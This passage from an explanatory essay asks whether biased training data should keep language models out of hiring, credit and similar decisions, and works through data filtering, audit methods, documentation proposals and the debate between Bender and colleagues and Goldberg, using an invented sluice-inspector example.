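# Whether biased training data should limit the use of language models in real decisions

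## How text becomes a decision, and what bias means at each step

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Employers have begun to use the models to process job applications, and researchers are testing them on credit files and on sorting emergency patients. Each of these uses can lead to a consequential decision, which is one that grants or denies a person something important, such as a job, a loan, a home, a school place or a treatment.

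Language models learn from text that contains prejudice, gaps and errors. People disagree about whether this is a reason to keep the models out of consequential decisions or to limit their role in them. The disagreement is harder to follow because people use "bias" for several different things, which arise at different points between the original text and the final decision.

### One application, step by step

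Suppose Anna Keller applies for a job as a sluice inspector, an invented occupation, and the employer runs her application through a language model. Much of what shapes the model's answer happened before she wrote her CV.

The first step is collecting text. Developers take most of it from the public web, usually through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Allen Institute for AI has documented this process in unusual detail by publishing every stage of the making of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a starting collection of 252.6 billion web documents. Even a collection that large doesn't represent people equally. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an active minority of users writes most of what is on the web, and people from rich, educated, Western countries are over-represented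 among them.

The Olmo team then filtered out spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A small sorting program then scored each document for quality. The team had trained it with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of poor text. In the team's illustration, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents drop out and the top 5% appear seven times. The team also raised the share of pages on science and software, because small trial models did better on tests with such a mix. Any of these choices could change how often the text mentions women and sluice inspectors together, though none was about either.

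Filters remove text by or about some groups at higher rates than others. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automatic filters over web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, than the English associated with White Americans. Which group loses more text can depend on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied a list of forbidden words that removed 4.2% of the text naming Western women and 2.3% of the text naming Western men. A quality filter modelled on popular web pages removed more of the text naming the men, 44.6% compared with 33.1% for the women.

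The developer then trains the model on the remaining text. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model predicts the next word or part of a word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Olmo 3 went through as many as 5.9 trillion of these words and word parts. If "he" usually follows "the sluice inspector said that" in the text, the model comes to give "he" a high probability, even though nobody writes a rule about women into it at this stage. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and found that social biases emerged very early in pretraining and mostly stayed stable afterwards.

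Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and often also rewards it for answers that a program can check. This process can weaken a bias, for example if the developer marks down stereotyped answers, but it can also add one. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested an Olmo model after each stage and found a preference for harmless options that was absent after pretraining and after the example answers, but strong after training on pairs. A related model whose pairs ranked reasoning instead of conduct never developed this preference. The preference has nothing to do with race or sex, but it shows that post-training can leave a model with a tendency that its pretraining text did not supply. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026),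 in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, suspect that something similar explains why newer models differ from an older one in how they treat Black-sounding and White-sounding names. Their explanation fits poorly with the stability that *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reports.

Keller's application first enters at this step. The employer writes a prompt, the instruction sent to the model with the job posting and the CV. Both the wording and the kind of answer requested matter. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs and write a short recommendation for the same CVs. The size of the effect of the candidate's apparent sex differed across the three outputs.

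Last, a person or program acts on the answer. A program may send the rejection by itself, but more often a recruiter looks first. In one survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. This review is a limited safeguard because people can follow biased recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for interview. Without recommendations, or with ones that favoured neither group, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and the most extreme ones backed only one group, so the 90% figure shows how far people will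 follow biased recommendations rather than how far they do in ordinary hiring. How recruiters use the recommendations may matter too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, candidate lists were fairest between men and women when recruiters went through the recommended candidates first and then searched for more by hand.

Later models may learn from the records of hiring decisions, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists feedback among its nine sources of bias.

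Responsibility is divided between the company that offers the model and the employer that uses it. The company controls, or can at least find out about, the steps from collection to post-training, while the employer controls the prompt and what happens to the answer. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, call the two the provider and the deployer. Much of the dispute over biased training data arises because, as they concede, researchers still have no firm understanding of how a provider's choice of text affects fairness when a deployer uses the model.

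### Four things that people call bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the phrase "biased data" is too broad to help find a remedy. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles. She adds more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it marks women down. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes because the program learned from ratings by people who had marked women down, and the new ratings came from the same people.

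Her sample was unrepresentative. A collection of text is unrepresentative when some people, places or ways of speaking appear in it less often than they should, which can happen even if no sentence in it is hostile to anyone. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in as few as 0.007% of the documents in one large collection.

His trouble was closer to prejudice in the text itself, where the words demean or stereotype a group. A collection can have plenty of text about a group and still have this fault. The three native speakers who read samples for Deas and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the African American Language texts in a widely used collection reinforced stereotypes. Prejudice is much harder to count than dialect, though, and the readers agreed with one another no better than chance on that question, so the figure is rough.

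Bias can also mean a systematic error about the world, where a model's statements are repeatedly wrong in the same direction. Some things that people call biased are not errors in this sense. Suresh and Guttag note that in 2018 women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" in which 5% of the pictures showed women would therefore have been accurate. Someone might still object to the state of the world it reflected, or to the harm of repeating it, but better data would not resolve either objection.

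The fourth kind of bias is an unequal decision, in which one person gets a worse answer than another because of the group they belong to. The other three kinds can lead to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a well-known health-care program that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Cost did not track need equally well in every group, so this factual error made the program sort patients unfairly. But a model may also treat a man and a woman with the same CV differently when its picture of an occupation is accurate, or give them the same answer when that picture is false.

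### Four numbers for one occupation

In the invented example of the sluice inspectors, 40 in every 100 are women. This is the rate in the world, meaning how often something is actually true of a group.

The rate in the text is how often a claim, such as that a sluice inspector is a woman, appears in the training text, whether stated or implied. Suppose 20% of the passages that reveal an inspector's sex are about women. The rate in the output is how often the same claim appears, stated or implied, in the model's answers. If a researcher requests 1,000 short stories about a sluice inspector and the inspector is a woman in 150 of them, the rate in the output is 15%.

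The decision gap is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between groups whose applications are otherwise identical. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If the model recommends an interview for 300 of the CVs with men's names (30%) and 270 of those with women's names (27%), the decision gap is three percentage points.

Now let the developer post-train the model so that half of its stories are about women, and let the researcher repeat both tests.

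| Quantity | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the world (women among inspectors) | 40% | 40% |
| Rate in the text | 20% | 20% |
| Rate in the output | 15% | 50% |
| Decision gap (men minus women) | 3 points | 3 points |

Before the change, the model had fairly high fidelity, which is the closeness of its output to the patterns in its text. It was five points from the text and 25 from the world. It is now 30 points from the text and ten from the world, so it has lost fidelity and gained truth, though it overstates the number of women. The gap in the last row has not changed, but it could have closed or turned in favour of women. The first three rows don't determine the fourth, because writing a story and answering a question about a particular CV are different tasks.

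### How researchers measure the gap

The test with the 1,000 CVs is a correspondence audit. Labour economists devised the method to study human employers, sending out applications that differed only in a sign of group membership, usually the name. The formula is short:

**decision gap = (favourable rate for group A − favourable rate for group B) × 100**

The rates are fractions between 0 and 1, so the result is in percentage points. A positive number means the decisions favour group A. Gao and colleagues used White-sounding names for group A and Black-sounding names for group B. They took 6,006 real job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and sex. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no.

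The gap comes only from pairs whose two versions receive different answers. Suppose that, of the 1,000 pairs of sluice inspectors, both versions get a yes in 250, neither does in 680, only the man does in 50, and only the woman does in 20. The gap is (50 − 20) ÷ 1,000 × 100, or three points, as before. To check whether chance could have produced it, Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which subtracts one from the difference between the last two counts, squares the result and divides it by the sum of those counts. Here that is 29² ÷ 70, or about 12. Chance alone would give a figure above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the gap is probably real.

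The method's weak point is its reliance on names, which hint at social class as well as race, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge of their own audit in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Real CVs also contain other cues to a person's identity, so Keita and colleagues added pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases to theirs. This is more realistic, but it makes it harder to tell which cues affected the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which changing the cues for the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

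### Treatment and impact

American discrimination law has two concepts that roughly match two ways Keller could lose out. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. If the model rejects Anna Keller but accepts the same CV from Thomas Keller, that looks like disparate treatment. Courts usually want evidence of intent as well, and it is not obvious what would count as such evidence when the answer came from a program with no intentions.

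Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification. Suppose the model marks down everyone with a two-year break in employment. It applies this rule to men and women alike, but if more women have taken such breaks, more women will fail. The employer would then have to show that the break is relevant to inspecting sluices.

A correspondence audit cannot detect this second problem, since both versions of each CV contain the same break. Detecting it requires comparing how real applicants fare. A common rule of thumb, which Raman and colleagues mention as an example of a fixed fairness target, is that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. If 30% of the men who actually apply get an interview and 21% of the women do, the ratio is 70% and the employer would need to explain the difference. The audit's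 rates of 30% for men and 27% for women give a ratio of 90%, which passes the rule even though each woman had the same CV as a man.

### Deciding, ranking and advising

How much this matters to Keller depends on what the employer uses the model for. If the model's yes or no is final, the decision gap directly measures the harm.

When a language model scores or ranks candidates, the employer still has to choose a cutoff. A small difference in scores changes the outcome only for candidates near that cutoff. In a ranking, one candidate can move up only if another moves down, and ranking also introduces arbitrary effects of its own. Vohra and Ravikiran had five models assess the same applications in three ways: a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking. In the rankings, the advantage of being first on the list of applications was about as large as any difference between racial groups that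 they measured.

When a model advises, it writes a summary or recommendation for a person who then makes the decision. There may be no score to compare, and the bias may be in the adjectives. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million summaries of synthetic CVs under different names, separating the facts the models took from each CV from the evaluative language they added. Most of the variation between names was in the evaluative language, and it carried over into later hiring judgements by models. To measure the decision gap here, a researcher has to follow the advice through to the person's choice.

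People take three main positions on whether models should have any of these jobs. Some hold that models should stay out of consequential decisions until outsiders can inspect both their training text and their behavior. Others answer that a model that faithfully reflects its text is already useful, because the text is a record of the world and attempts to correct it can introduce new errors. A third group holds that only the results count, and that a model should be allowed to take part if its decisions are better and fairer than those of the people who would otherwise make them.

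## The case for waiting until data and behaviour can be inspected

People who want language models kept out of consequential decisions for now usually begin with the training text and how little anyone outside the developer knows about it. Their best-known source is a conference paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), which asked whether language models had grown too big. It uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Two of its four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's team on AI ethics. Gebru says Google fired her when she refused to make major revisions before releasing the paper (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, *What's in the Chatterbox?*, 2022). Mitchell lost her job in the dispute that followed.

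### Who writes the text and whose text survives

Bender and colleagues argue that even a collection of billions of web pages doesn't represent everybody, because people are left out at every stage. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early models, on pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and the places they go instead are harder for a crawler to find. The paper gives the example of older people who blog about age discrimination. Crawlers find pages by following links, and few other pages link to these blogs.

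Filtering then removes more. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a program that kept the web pages most similar to GPT-2's training text, and nobody had measured what it discarded. Another large collection excludes every page that contains any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which also removes sites where gay and transgender people write about their own lives. The losses don't always match what the paper would suggest, though, because Stranisci and Hardmeier's quality filter was more likely to remove text naming Western men.

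A larger collection isn't necessarily a more diverse one. Collecting ten times as many pages from the same places by the same rules mostly adds more text by the same people. Bender and colleagues also say that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the text than in the population, but they have less evidence for this. They cite figures on who uses the sites, and counts of GPT-2's training documents that came from unreliable news sites (272,000) or from forums that Reddit had banned (63,000). They cite nothing that compares the opinions in the text with the opinions people hold.

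Training text also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more articles about shootings of Black people, wrote them sooner, and updated the articles on earlier shootings. A model trained before then would have learned from the older versions. Bender and colleagues call this danger "value-lock", in which technology that relies on the model keeps older, less inclusive views in circulation after society has moved on. They thought full retraining would cost too much to keep up with such changes, though further training on well-chosen text might help. Adding recent text alone may not solve the problem. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks about unemployment law and gets the old version because it appears in the training text far more often than the new one.

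Bender and colleagues' last complaint about the training data is that nobody can check it. They say a developer has "documentation debt" when its dataset is undocumented and has grown too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, outsiders can't trace a bias to its source or hold anyone responsible for it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can afford to document. It also recommends choosing what goes in instead of taking everything and weeding it later, though the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected that a model of language may be more useful if it reflects how people actually write. It advises teams to imagine that a project has failed and work back to the likely causes, and to consult the people it might harm. This advice is for researchers deciding what to build,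 and the paper discusses consequential decisions only briefly. It warns that when a language model helps to classify people's texts, its biases can affect who gets what, and that neither the user nor the person judged is likely to notice. It doesn't recommend that employers or hospitals stop using the models.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its training data, Gizmodo quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic, a company that analyses datasets, as saying that nobody could make an informed decision about where *not* to use a model without knowing its biases. Bender made much the same point about matching a model to a use. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, she recommends that anyone deciding whether to adopt such a system ask whether the training data represent the situations in which people will use it, whether anyone has tested it for that use, and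 what recourse people have if it harms them. She says that if the answer is unavailable, that is a strong reason to refuse. In the book she was discussing, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna also reject the claim that the technology is too new to regulate, according to a review by net.wars (2025).

### Datasheets and model cards

Two proposals from 2018 set out what the missing documentation should contain. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took their idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. They think a faulty dataset can disrupt a program just as a faulty capacitor can disrupt a circuit. They also draw on medicine, where drug trials with too narrow a range of participants produced drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for people of some ages, sexes and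 races. In 2014 the American drug regulator promoted a plan to publish trial results by subgroup.

In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer several dozen questions about it, including who made it, why, and with whose money, which groups of people it identifies and in what proportions, whether the people in it knew about the collection and agreed to it, and what the makers removed. Gebru and colleagues want the makers to write the answers by hand, because having to answer might change what they collect. They also state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Under any rule built on datasheets, an outsider must therefore either trust the datasheet or check the data.

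A model card is the equivalent for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages that gives test results for each group separately and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper cites a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. She lost because the company employed many women and many Black people, even though the women were White secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factory, which left no jobs for Black women. A card should also list uses that the developer advises against. For Anna Keller's employer, it might give the interview rates for men and women with identical CVs, or list screening applicants as an unsuitable use.

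Mitchell and colleagues ask for less about training data. They concede that a full description may be impossible in practice and would accept basic facts, such as how well different groups are represented. So even people who want more openness have not always made disclosure of the data a condition.

Both ideas became popular with researchers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has adopted model cards. Some writers now treat documentation as compulsory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that a registry admit no training dataset without a datasheet. Documentation doesn't necessarily help Keller, who may never see it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than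 the people the models affect.

### Models that nobody can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to any model that is secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Documentation alone wouldn't meet her objection, because a language model would still be too complicated to follow even if its developer had published every word of the training text.

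The usual remedy is a second, simpler program that explains the first. Rudin thinks this makes little sense. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, and if it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She compares it with a three-line rule, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two are about equally accurate on records from Broward County in Florida. A defendant could check the short rule herself, but mistakes in COMPAS are easy to make and hard to find. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130)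 of containing at least one mistake. The company that sells the score loses nothing if such a mistake keeps someone in prison.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. As a weaker alternative, she would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable models are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is stricter. It accepts black boxes in such decisions only if they are absolutely necessary, and expresses doubt that they ever are.

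The comparison with COMPAS doesn't transfer easily to language models. Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of arrests, where simple models often do as well as complicated ones. A CV is free text, and if no readable model can assess it equally well, her rule allows a language model. An employer might still avoid the problem by asking for the relevant facts on a form and scoring them with a simple formula.

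### Prediction as a reason to refuse

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization in general, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked eight important systems, used for purposes such as bail, hiring, credit and child protection. They looked for seven faults and found at least partial evidence of every fault in every system, though some of that evidence came from similar systems or from their own analysis.

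One fault is that the training data don't match the place where the system is used. The developers of another risk score for defendants used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted the score, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and Wang and colleagues report that too many people were detained as a result. Another fault is that people can't contest a decision. The Dutch government fell over a scandal in which a program for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data that they had no way to fix.

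Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, unless the developer can show how a particular one avoids the faults. The abstract of the 2024 version makes the more restrained claim that the systems "fail on [their] own terms", meaning that they don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their sellers promise.

A language model that gives a yes or no on Keller's CV doesn't quite fit their definition, because nobody trained it to predict how well sluice inspectors do their jobs. It is closer to what they call automated judgment, in which a program learns from past human decisions and has every weakness of human judgment except inconsistency. Some of the seven faults could still apply, since the people in the training text may differ from the applicants, and Keller would struggle to contest an answer that nobody can explain to her.

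### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for waiting, but together they supply its premises:

1. The text that language models learn from misrepresents some groups and leaves out much of what others write.
2. These faults can lead a model to treat members of those groups worse in consequential decisions.
3. Nobody can tell whether a particular model does this without inspecting its data and its behaviour.
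4. The people it judges usually can't refuse the model, see how it works or find out that it has made a mistake about them.
5. No one should expose others to a serious risk that they can't refuse, see or correct without first showing that the risk is acceptable.

Therefore, nobody should use a language model for a consequential decision until outsiders have inspected its data and behaviour and the results are acceptable.

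The first four premises are empirical and the fifth is moral. The first has good support. The second has less than its defenders sometimes suggest, since biased text doesn't guarantee biased decisions. The third combines two claims that are easier to judge separately. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats men and women alike must look at its behaviour, but may not need to look at its data if the behaviour can be tested thoroughly enough.

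Bender and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that testing can reveal a model's biases. The programs researchers use to score a model's text are unreliable, and one well-known program rates sentences as more toxic merely because they mention certain minorities. Testers also have to know in advance which groups to test for. American researchers usually begin with race and sex as American law understands them, and may miss a group that suffers discrimination elsewhere. Finally, people disagree about what counts as harm, and their views change. The first reason matters less for a correspondence audit, because it counts yes-or-no answers instead of scoring text. The second applies in full, because an audit that varies only names suggesting race and sex won't reveal a bias against people with disabilities. A description of the training text could suggest which groups to add to the test.

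### Why the employer should have to prove it

The fifth premise puts the burden of proof on whoever supplies or uses the model. Wang and colleagues say critics have so far had to demonstrate harm for each system in turn, and they want to reverse that burden. They offer 27 questions for developers and users to answer before they deploy a system.

Part of their reason is that power over other people needs a justification. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the question of whether a system should have power over people at all comes before the question of whether it uses that power fairly. The person judged rarely has a say in this. Okerlund and colleagues warn that people from disadvantaged groups may not get to decide when or how they encounter a language model. They also warn that individuals will have to bear the errors alone, because the models are opaque and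 look objective.

Asking the employer for evidence is also practical, because the employer can produce it. In the sluice inspector example, 50 of the 730 women's CVs that the model rejected got an interview under a man's name. If Keller is among the rejected women, there is about a one-in-15 chance that a man's name would have changed her result, but she sees only her own rejection and can't tell whether she is one of the 50. The employer has the model, the prompt and the CVs, and can run the comparison.

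An employer cannot answer every question about a system, because it doesn't know what the developer put into the training text. Bender advises refusing a system when the answers are unavailable. The developer would then have to disclose them or lose the customer.

However, the burden-of-proof argument also applies to human decisions. A recruiter has power over Keller too, and she can't see into the recruiter's mind either. Treating the model more strictly therefore requires a further reason, such as that one model can repeat the same mistake at thousands of employers. Wang and colleagues also argue that human decision-makers can debate what is fair and change their minds, whereas an automated system applies one fixed definition of fairness to everyone.

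### Four demands of different strength

"Wait until it can be inspected" can mean several things, and people who agree on the five premises may still disagree about what to do.

The most sweeping demand is that language models not be used at all in consequential decisions. Marcus (2024), a critic of the AI industry, comes close to this in *Taming Silicon Valley*. He says that someone refused a loan should be able to ask what went wrong, but that nobody knows exactly why a language model produces a given answer. If we took this seriously, he says, we would wait for better technology. Neither published data nor good test results would meet that objection.

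A narrower demand is that models be used only after their training data are disclosed. Marcus says the bare minimum is a list of everything a model was trained on, and Schmidt's complaint about GPT-4 supports the same demand. Outsiders could then check the data for missing groups and hostile text, but a model whose data passed that check could still treat Keller unfairly.

Others would permit **use only after behaviour is tested**. Model cards fit this demand best because they focus on test results for each group and make details of the data optional. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, would first ask whether the program measures what the decision is supposed to depend on. A model could treat men and women identically and still be useless at finding good inspectors. Wang and colleagues describe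 a case that shows why someone other than the seller should do the testing. The health-care company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After hundreds of hospitals had installed it, an outside study found a score of 0.63.

Finally, some would support **a ban in named domains**. Rudin's proposal would probably rule out using language models to predict reoffending, since simple and accurate models already exist for that. Wang and colleagues suggest deciding which domains deserve the strictest treatment by asking how severe the consequences are, whether a government is making the decision, whether it imposes a burden or grants an opportunity, and how much choice people have. By these standards, bail deserves much stricter treatment than hiring,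 because a defendant faces one court while a job applicant can try another employer. But that assumes employers judge applicants differently. If most of them used the same language model, Keller would be assessed by that model at each one.

Someone could combine these demands by wanting a ban for bail decisions, tests for hiring and only a datasheet for holiday advertising. Washington, writing for organisations that serve the public, asks for carefully chosen data, regular testing and outside scrutiny, but does not call for a general ban. Testing beforehand might have helped in one case she reports, where a chatbot at Austria's employment agency steered women towards cooking and nursing and men towards computing.

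### Can anyone meet the condition?

One objection to waiting is that it would never end. Nobody can read billions of documents, and no test can rule out every bias.

Outsiders can inspect a large collection of training data without reading all of it, provided they can search the text and see what the developer did to it. Olmo 3's developers documented their work, which shows that size need not prevent documentation. Developers who keep their data secret do so partly by choice. Gizmodo reported at the time that OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4.

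The demand for testing is harder to answer. If a model must be proven free of bias, none will pass, and requiring the test amounts to banning use. Wang and colleagues come close to this position when they say that a developer may rebut the presumption against its system, but also that none of the seven faults has a technical fix, which leaves the developer little to rebut it with. An achievable condition would need a pass mark. For hiring, it might set a maximum decision gap for the employer's own prompt, require a check of selection rates among real applicants, and give rejected applicants a way to appeal. People would argue about where to set the maximum, but they could tell whether an employer had stayed within it.

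### Does waiting leave people to biased human judges?

The other objection is that Keller gains nothing from a delay if the recruiter who reads her CV in the meantime is more prejudiced than the model. People do discriminate, so their decisions will also harm some applicants during the delay.

Supporters of waiting can reply that employers have other options besides a language model and a recruiter's unaided judgment. Wang and colleagues point to research in which well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. They also argue that the best remedy may lie outside the decision. A court worried about defendants missing their hearings could help them get there instead of trying to predict who won't appear. While waiting, an employer can still learn about the model by running it on old applications and comparing its answers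 with what recruiters decided, without acting on those answers.

These replies work only up to a point. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would either share its flaws or do other serious harm. So the case for waiting depends on what would happen otherwise. This is a particular problem for those who insist that the data be disclosed. Suppose an employer's tests show that a model treats men and women more equally than the employer's recruiters do, but the developer won't publish the training text. Refusing the model would expose women to more discrimination for the sake of information that might not change the decision. People who ask only for tests don't face this problem, because the tests would show whether the model or the recruiters are fairer.

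## The case for models that reflect their text faithfully

Some users want a model to reflect its training text closely, even when that text is prejudiced, which Bender and colleagues treat as a danger. Goldberg (2021) made this point in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, though he endorsed most of their paper. He thinks it is an open question whether a model should reflect its data as they are or the world as somebody believes it should be, and that Bender and colleagues answer it without admitting it is open. Goldberg considers the first option at least as valid. The second requires someone to decide what the world should be like, and he thinks Bender and colleagues decided this from a left-leaning North American standpoint.

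### Limiting the model or limiting the application

Goldberg gives the example of a website that uses a language model to find abusive comments. If the developer has removed every slur from the training text, the model won't recognise one in a comment and will miss the abuse. Goldberg also argues that researchers who study a society through the texts it left behind need a model that keeps the prejudices in those texts. Charles Bukowski wrote misogynist stories and J. D. Salinger's characters swear, and Goldberg asks why a model shouldn't be able to write such things too.

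He accepts that offensive language is out of place on many occasions, perhaps most, but he doubts that the remedy belongs in the language model itself. When a developer limits a model by filtering its training text or post-training it, the limits apply to everyone who uses the model. A company can instead limit its own application by controlling what goes into the model and how the application uses the answers. An app that writes bedtime stories can block swearing, while a moderation tool that runs on the same model can still recognize slurs. Similarly, Anna Keller's employer could delete the names from the CVs without changing the model's association between sluice inspectors and men.

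Limits built into an application can be tailored to each use, but they depend on every company knowing what to guard against. For example, removing the name from a CV may not hide the applicant's gender, because the CV may still mention a women's rowing club.

### What the replies changed

Goldberg had read Bender and colleagues as setting rules for a good model, for example that it shouldn't produce phrases such as "woman doctors" as often as its training text does. The day after posting his criticism, he acknowledged that someone might read the same pages as a list of risks, which leaves developers free to decide how to respond. Several people who replied to his post had read them that way. One pointed out that the warnings are conditional, describing what could happen if a model's abusive text reaches the public. Bender and colleagues do recommend choosing training text carefully, but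 a developer can do that and still keep slurs in the text.

A more damaging objection was that even if a model should reflect how people use language, text from the web may be a poor sample of it. One commenter accused Goldberg of moving from claims about "the data" to claims about "the world", and gave the example of GPT-3, which associated Muslims with terrorism although the great majority of the world's two billion Muslims have nothing to do with it. Goldberg answered that he had chosen his words on purpose. "The data is reflective of the data," he wrote, and text from Reddit shows how people write on Reddit. This much narrower position is easier to defend, but it doesn't support the claim, which has since entered American law, that correcting a model's outputs makes them less true.

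A later commenter made a better argument for taking text as it comes, which is that people who select text have prejudices too. Someone who thinks Reddit is worthless will take only a little of it and never find out what the rest contained. Small, carefully chosen collections can also miss small groups. The commenter's example was a set of 1,000 German credit records that researchers often use to study fairness. Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would contain fewer than one Sorb on average.

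None of this supports letting a model decide whether Keller gets an interview. In Goldberg's examples, the user wants to recognise, study or imitate language. The employer wants to know whether Keller can inspect sluices, and even a perfect record of how people write about inspectors wouldn't tell them. Goldberg himself says that many applications need care to avoid hurting minority groups.

A model that reflects its text faithfully can help with decisions that depend on what people think or how they speak. Researchers have had models stand in for survey respondents, and judges have consulted models about what ordinary people mean by a word. An insurance payment or the length of a prison sentence may depend on that meaning.

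### Simulated survey respondents

The idea of the simulated respondent owes much to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Out of One, Many* that a language model has many biases rather than one, because its training text comes from many kinds of people. If a researcher describes a particular kind of person to the model, it should answer as such people do. They call the degree to which it does so "algorithmic fidelity". This differs from fidelity as defined earlier, because it compares the model's output with people instead of with text. A model can have high algorithmic fidelity only if its training text represents those people well enough and it has learned that text well enough.

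Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person descriptions of thousands of real participants in American surveys, giving details such as race, sex, age, party and church attendance. They fed each description to GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and recorded how it continued the text. They call the result a "silicon sample".

The method partly answers the objection that the web is a poor sample of the population. In simplified form, the share of people who vote a certain way is

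**P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)**

where V is the vote, B is a background, P(B) is the share of people with that background, P(V | B) is the share of them who vote that way, and Σ means adding up over all backgrounds. Suppose 30% of townspeople and 60% of country people support a candidate, and the population is half and half. The true figure is 45%. If townspeople wrote 80% of the text, a model that reflected the text as a whole would give 36%. The researcher can correct this by describing equal numbers of townspeople and country people to the model. But the correction only changes how much each group counts. If the text gives a false picture of what country people think, the error remains.

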